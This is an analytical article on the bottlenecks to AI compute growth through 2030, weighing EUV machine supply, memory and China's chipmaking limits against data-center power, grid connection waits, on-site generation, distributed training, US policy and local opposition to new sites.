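But memory demand per accelerator is also rising. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, and each bit will take more wafer area. A memory glut would therefore probably require both new plants and slower AI spending, in which case something other than memory would be limiting AI. Under either forecast, the memory shortage would ease little before 2028.

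### The EUV ceiling

Patel expects the main limit by 2028 or 2029 to be ASML's production of EUV machines, which are needed to make both processors and memory. His estimate is based on the 2 million EUV passes needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips, including 1.1 million for the 3-nanometer wafers.

A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

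2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. He counts 250 to 300 machines already in use. ASML's deliveries through 2030, including about 100 that year, would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

The result depends on several simplifications. Machines that arrive in 2030 will contribute little that year, because installation and testing take many months. Some of the machines will also be needed to make advanced chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

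For simplicity, Patel leaves out that the machines are getting faster. ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. But more memory per accelerator would require more passes, because memory accounts for most of the passes beyond the first 1.1 million.

| Assumptions for 2030 | New AI chips a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate: 700 machines, all for AI | 200 GW |
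| Only the 600 or so machines delivered before 2030 | 170 GW |
| 700 machines, half their time for AI | 100 GW |
| 700 machines, all for AI and 50% faster | 300 GW |
| 700 machines, all for AI, with twice the memory per gigawatt | About 140 GW |
| 600 machines, half their time for AI, 50% faster | About 130 GW |

These illustrations are not forecasts, but they show that 200 gigawatts is neither a firm maximum nor a likely outcome. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. Every ten extra machines would add almost 3 gigawatts a year at Patel's rate.

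Chip designers can also reduce the number of EUV steps. TSMC's N3E process needs far fewer than the first version of N3. Patel thinks a new type of DRAM with vertically stacked memory cells could sharply reduce EUV use per bit, but not until the end of the decade or later.

Developers say they want more than this. Patel says OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030 and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as Altman. These add up to about 256 gigawatts a year. About a quarter of the machines could supply Altman's 52 gigawatts, but there would not be enough machines to supply the full amount.

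The ceiling is also too low for chip sales to keep growing at their recent rate. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and chips were four times as efficient as the H100, new chips would need about 86 gigawatts in 2028, 215 in 2029 and 540 in 2030. The 2028 figure might be possible, but the 2029 figure exceeds Patel's estimate for 2030, and the 2030 figure exceeds every estimate in the table.

By contrast, the limited supply of EUV machines need not prevent the training run that Epoch AI forecast for 2030. That run would use about 6 gigawatts, and even 100 gigawatts of new chips a year would be enough for it several times over.

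Chipmakers might be able to avoid the ceiling by returning to older factories that don't need EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pointed out that Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the 7-nanometer A100 when both use the same number format. Dylan Patel replied that the gap is much larger in practice, because models run across many chips and older systems lose time moving data between them. He still thinks companies might make new 7-nanometer accelerators if compute became valuable enough.

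### China's separate limit

Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories already make 7-nanometer chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing some layers several times. This takes longer and leaves more room for errors. China's AI compute is widely thought to be limited more by access to chips and chipmaking equipment than by electricity.

Patel says all of China's 7- and 14-nanometer capacity uses DUV machines, an older type that China imports from ASML. He expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030 and guesses it will make about 100 a year, though he calls that "a shot in the dark". ASML makes hundreds a year now. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production.

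Imported accelerators could raise the limit sooner, but that depends on US export policy. When US export licenses seemed likely, Nvidia arranged for Amkor to package H200s for China. In November 2026, Eastmoney (东方财富网) listed new US export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia.

China's disadvantage may be smaller than you would expect from its factories. Huawei has put two processors in one package to get more computing power from an older process. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper generation, although he puts both on the same process generation, so most of that gain must come from better chip design and networking, not finer circuits. Chinese companies could copy some of these improvements, though Patel argues that others in Nvidia's Rubin would not work at 7 nanometers.

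Patel also thinks China could overtake the West in chip production if advanced AI takes until about 2035 to arrive, because China is building the whole supply chain in one country. Before 2030, he expects the gap in computing power to widen. He forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and said Chinese AI developers were not expanding nearly as fast.

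## Checking whether data centers can get enough electricity

Developers also need enough electricity to run the chips they buy. TSMC's customers told C.C. Wei in January 2026 that chip supply limited them more than power did, but several of the industry's best-known executives have worried more about power.

### What executives mean by a power shortage

A company that complains about power may be short of power plants, a grid connection, equipment such as transformers, or a finished building.

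Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024 that the GPU shortage was easing and that energy would limit AI next, because new power plants and transmission lines need permits that can take years. At the time, nobody had built a one-gigawatt training site. Amazon's New Carlisle site has since passed that size, and in 2025 Meta announced a one-gigawatt site in Ohio and one in Louisiana that could grow to five gigawatts. On the podcast again in April 2025, Zuckerberg listed energy alongside chips, networking, buildings and permits, so he seems to have gone from expecting one bottleneck to expecting several.

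In early 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that chips had been scarce the year before, that transformers would be next, and that electricity would run short in 2025. He still worries about power, but now points to equipment and permits. In a March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel recounted Musk's complaint that the wait for one kind of gas turbine blade stretched beyond 2030. Musk also argues that nobody could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth, and wants to put data centers in space. But he also wants a chip factory larger than any in existence, so he evidently expects chips to run short too.

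Sam Altman has been consistent about what limits AI scaling, partly because he names almost every possible constraint. In February 2024 he wrote that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centers than anyone was planning. In September 2025 he proposed building a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, which is the 52 gigawatts a year mentioned earlier. This would require advances in chips, power and construction.

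In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready. At Davos in January 2026 he still talked about energy, but more about its cost than about missing buildings.

Other evidence supports Nadella's complaint. Patel said in March that several cloud companies, including Microsoft, had data center delays, and that some had less computing power to sell than they had promised. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction in February, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Even so, the industry added a record amount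 of capacity in 2025.

### The case that the US can find the power

Patel thinks power is a much easier problem than chips, because there are many ways to generate electricity and only one company that makes EUV machines. Three companies make the large combined-cycle turbines, which burn gas and use the waste heat to generate more electricity. Together, the three companies could produce about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, though only part would go to AI. But Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment in all, including some that adapt aircraft engines and others that make truck or ship engines. Nebius, a cloud company, is running ship engines to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries, could add more.

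These alternatives cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

His argument is convincing for the 20 to 30 gigawatts a year that he says the industry is adding now, but less so for the 200 gigawatts of new chips a year that he thinks EUV machines could support by 2030. He says that cooling and other losses add 20 to 30% to what the chips draw, and that PJM, the largest US grid, aims for about 20% spare generating capacity. On those figures, 200 gigawatts of chips would need about 300 gigawatts of power plants. If 70% of the chips went to the US, roughly its present share, the country would have to add about 210 gigawatts of power plants in a year. By Epoch AI's count, it added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants from 2000 to 2010.

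Construction workers could also run short, which Patel calls "a humongous constraint". At the peak of construction, about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people. The US has perhaps 800,000 electricians. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and factories in Asia to ship whole sections of data centers already wired and plumbed.

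### How long each step takes

A large site connected to the grid needs power plants to supply it, transmission lines to carry the electricity, a substation where it enters the site, and transformers to change the voltage. Epoch AI estimated the waits for these in 2024. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie published newer figures for transformers in 2025. Most of the other new figures come from the IEA, including those from its *World Energy Outlook* that *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported.

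| Step | Epoch AI's 2024 figure | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | Under 2 years to build | Advanced turbines sold out years ahead in 2026 |
| Transformer | Up to 2 years | About 2.5 years on average in mid-2025 |
| Grid connection | 5 years on average for a new power plant | 4 to 6 years for a new substation in 2026 |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | 4 to 6 years for a high-voltage line in 2026 |

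Waits for turbines and transformers have lengthened. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that the IEA still saw shortages of both in 2026. The figures for grid connections and transmission lines are harder to compare. Epoch AI's five-year figure is for power plants joining the grid, whereas a data center applies to its utility as a customer. The lower figure for transmission lines may reflect different kinds of line or different countries, so it is weak evidence that construction has sped up.

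The IEA estimates that a data center takes two to three years to build, and Sightline estimates less. So a developer who applies for a new substation when construction starts could have a building sit empty for two years or more. That would explain why Wei's customers began arranging power so far ahead.

### Why money doesn't remove the wait

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a developer could afford to build all the power plants it needed. An H100 cost about $30,000. A gas plant with carbon capture, which keeps most of the carbon dioxide out of the air, would cost about $4,000 for each H100 it powered and another $2,000 to run. That would add 20% to the cost of the chip. By 2030, Epoch AI expected a dollar to buy eight times as much computing power, and each operation to need a quarter of the electricity. A dollar's worth of chips would then draw twice as much power:

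($4,000 + $2,000) ÷ $30,000 × 2 = 40%

Without carbon capture, the same calculation gives less than 25%.

A company that pays more for a turbine mostly takes another buyer's place in the queue. According to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*, few foundries can make the heat-resistant blades and alloys for a turbine's hottest parts. Higher prices may persuade them to expand, but new production takes years to start. Between 2023 and 2025, some buyers foresaw the shortage and reserved turbines early, and Patel says they now charge others a premium. Google has already paid deposits for turbines it will receive in 2028 and 2029. Companies can still buy less efficient generators in 2026, but spending more won't get them a transmission line before regulators approve the route.

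### Generating power on site

A data center with its own generators can start operating before its grid connection is ready. Patel expects about half of new capacity to get its power this way by the end of the decade, and says gas equipment makers already have hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centers.

The IEA expects far less, estimating that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation could supply data centers worldwide by 2030, mostly in the US. It doubts that on-site power will be faster at large scale while turbines are scarce. Part of the gap could come from counting generators that have been ordered but aren't yet working. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, satellite tracking shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage.

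A data center that generates its own power without the grid as a backup also has to keep spare generators. Energy Central reported that, according to the IEA, such a data center needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. AI can also make demand rise or fall sharply within moments, and gas generators can't easily adjust that fast. Batteries can smooth these swings. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate that data centers could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

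Some of the largest plans may never produce power. Fermi America raised $746 million from investors for a 17-gigawatt site in Amarillo, Texas, but in April 2026 the site had no tenant or buildings, and the company's chief executive had left, according to Energy Central.

Nuclear power will probably come too late to matter much before 2030. Data center operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026, according to the IEA, but most of those reactors don't exist yet.

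### Using less power at peak hours

Utilities size the grid for the hottest or coldest days of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. If data centers cut their demand or switched to batteries on those days, the grid could supply more of them without new power plants. Patel thinks this could free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, though he concedes the regulation would be difficult.

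*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) gives a more careful estimate, which is lower but still large. Across 22 regions of the US grid, it found room for 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, and for 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. The study looked at generating capacity, however, and a local line or substation could still be too small.

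Cutting electricity use at times of high demand would cost a data center relatively little. Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI computing power costs about $10 billion a year. Giving up 0.25% of that would cost $25 million, whereas waiting a year for a full grid connection would cost the whole $10 billion. Training runs can pause for a few hours, but a company serving customers has to move their requests to another site or rely on batteries. In 2025, Google agreed with two utilities, in Indiana and Tennessee, to reduce AI work when electricity demand is high.

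More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, including power plants, batteries and data centers. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them.

### Training across several sites

In distributed training, each site works on part of a batch of data. The sites then exchange their updates to the model and start the next batch together, so a slow connection would leave the chips idle.

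Epoch AI tested this with a deliberately difficult example, in which an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber connects data centers across the US. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and each exchange needs two trips around the loop:

2 × 11,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.11 seconds, or 110 milliseconds

300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

If each batch held 60 million tokens, the run could process about 10^16 tokens, enough to use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. That is 300 times the compute Epoch AI forecast for a run in 2030, so the distance between sites would not prevent a run of the forecast size.

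The amount of data is a bigger problem. A model with 16 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 128 terabits at 8 bits each. A leading 2024 network switch could carry 51.2 terabits a second, so sending this data around the loop twice would take about 5 seconds. With only one such switch at each site, the largest possible training run would be about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, too small for the forecast.

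Developers can lay more fiber and use many switches at once. Epoch AI expected 8 to 32 faster switches between each pair of sites by 2030, carrying 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second. That would allow training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and the extra fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

Developers have since made distributed training routine. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the same approach. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was connecting a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin over a dedicated fiber network so that both could work on the same model. But nobody has tested the method at the scale of the 2030 forecast. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, used about 1/400 of the forecast compute.

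Post-training should be easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Different sites can generate these attempts separately and exchange updates less often. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on computers around the world.

Distributed training helps a developer that can get enough power across several sites combined but not at a single site. It doesn't reduce the total electricity AI needs.

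### What Washington has done

The US government has tried to shorten the wait mainly by changing rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to offer federal land for them. Patel says the administration has also made air pollution permits much easier to get.

Grid access has been slower to change. In 2024 Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data center, but two utilities objected that the data center would avoid paying its share of grid costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) refused to let the site take more than 300 megawatts directly from the plant, and in 2025 Amazon rewrote the deal to receive the power through the grid. That October, the energy secretary asked FERC to consider national rules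 for connecting large customers, with faster reviews for those willing to cut their demand. In December FERC told the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centers beside power plants.

The administration's record on generation is mixed. Semafor reported that it was trying to delay the closure of coal plants to help meet demand from data centers, which would keep existing supply but add none. Congress voted in 2025 to end tax credits for most new wind and solar projects. Developers canceled 1,891 US power projects that year, totaling 266 gigawatts, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). Clean energy made up 93% of the cancellations, while gas accounted for only 5 gigawatts. Many projects were probably speculative, so the real loss of future supply is smaller than 266 gigawatts.

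### Local opposition

Federal orders do little about zoning, which towns and counties control. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that another 45 projects worth $68 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) put the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion.

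The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, to 833 across 49 states, according to Data Center Watch. Residents object to higher electricity prices, water use, pollution and the loss of land. Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide bans on new data centers, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing that quarter.

Most of these totals combine delays with cancellations. Cancellations alone are fewer but also rising. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reported that local opposition ended 25 projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, and that those 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. If those projects were as large on average as the ones canceled in 2025, they would have used about 4 gigawatts, a fifth of the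 capacity Patel expected the US to add in all of 2026.

That comparison probably overstates the effect on supply. Many canceled projects would not have opened for years, and a developer can install its chips in another town instead. A vote against a project can also fail to stop it. Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

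Developers that generate their own power can face environmental objections. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines before it had air permits, and civil rights and environmental groups threatened to sue. The company later put more turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Patel thinks developers can avoid much of this trouble by building in remote parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico.

### More projects than the grids can support

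However, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026 listed Texas, along with Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, among the places where planned data centers far exceed what the grid can support. 东方财富网 reported that in some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would need more electricity than the whole region now uses at its peak.

These plans include duplicates and projects that developers will never build, so they don't measure the shortage. Projects already under construction are better evidence. The IEA used satellite images to count 93 large AI data centers being built. Together they will need about 50 gigawatts, roughly Great Britain's peak demand.

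O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI. Over four years, that is about 30 gigawatts a year. The lowest earlier estimate of what EUV machines could support was 100 gigawatts in 2030 alone. If the IEA is right, data centers and grids could limit AI scaling before EUV machines do.

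But the IEA's forecast also allows for shortages of memory and packaging, so it isn't an estimate of power supply alone. The forecast may also be too cautious. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* found that the capacity of specialized AI data centers had more than tripled in 18 months, or roughly doubled each year. Builders managed that despite the shortages of turbines and transformers.
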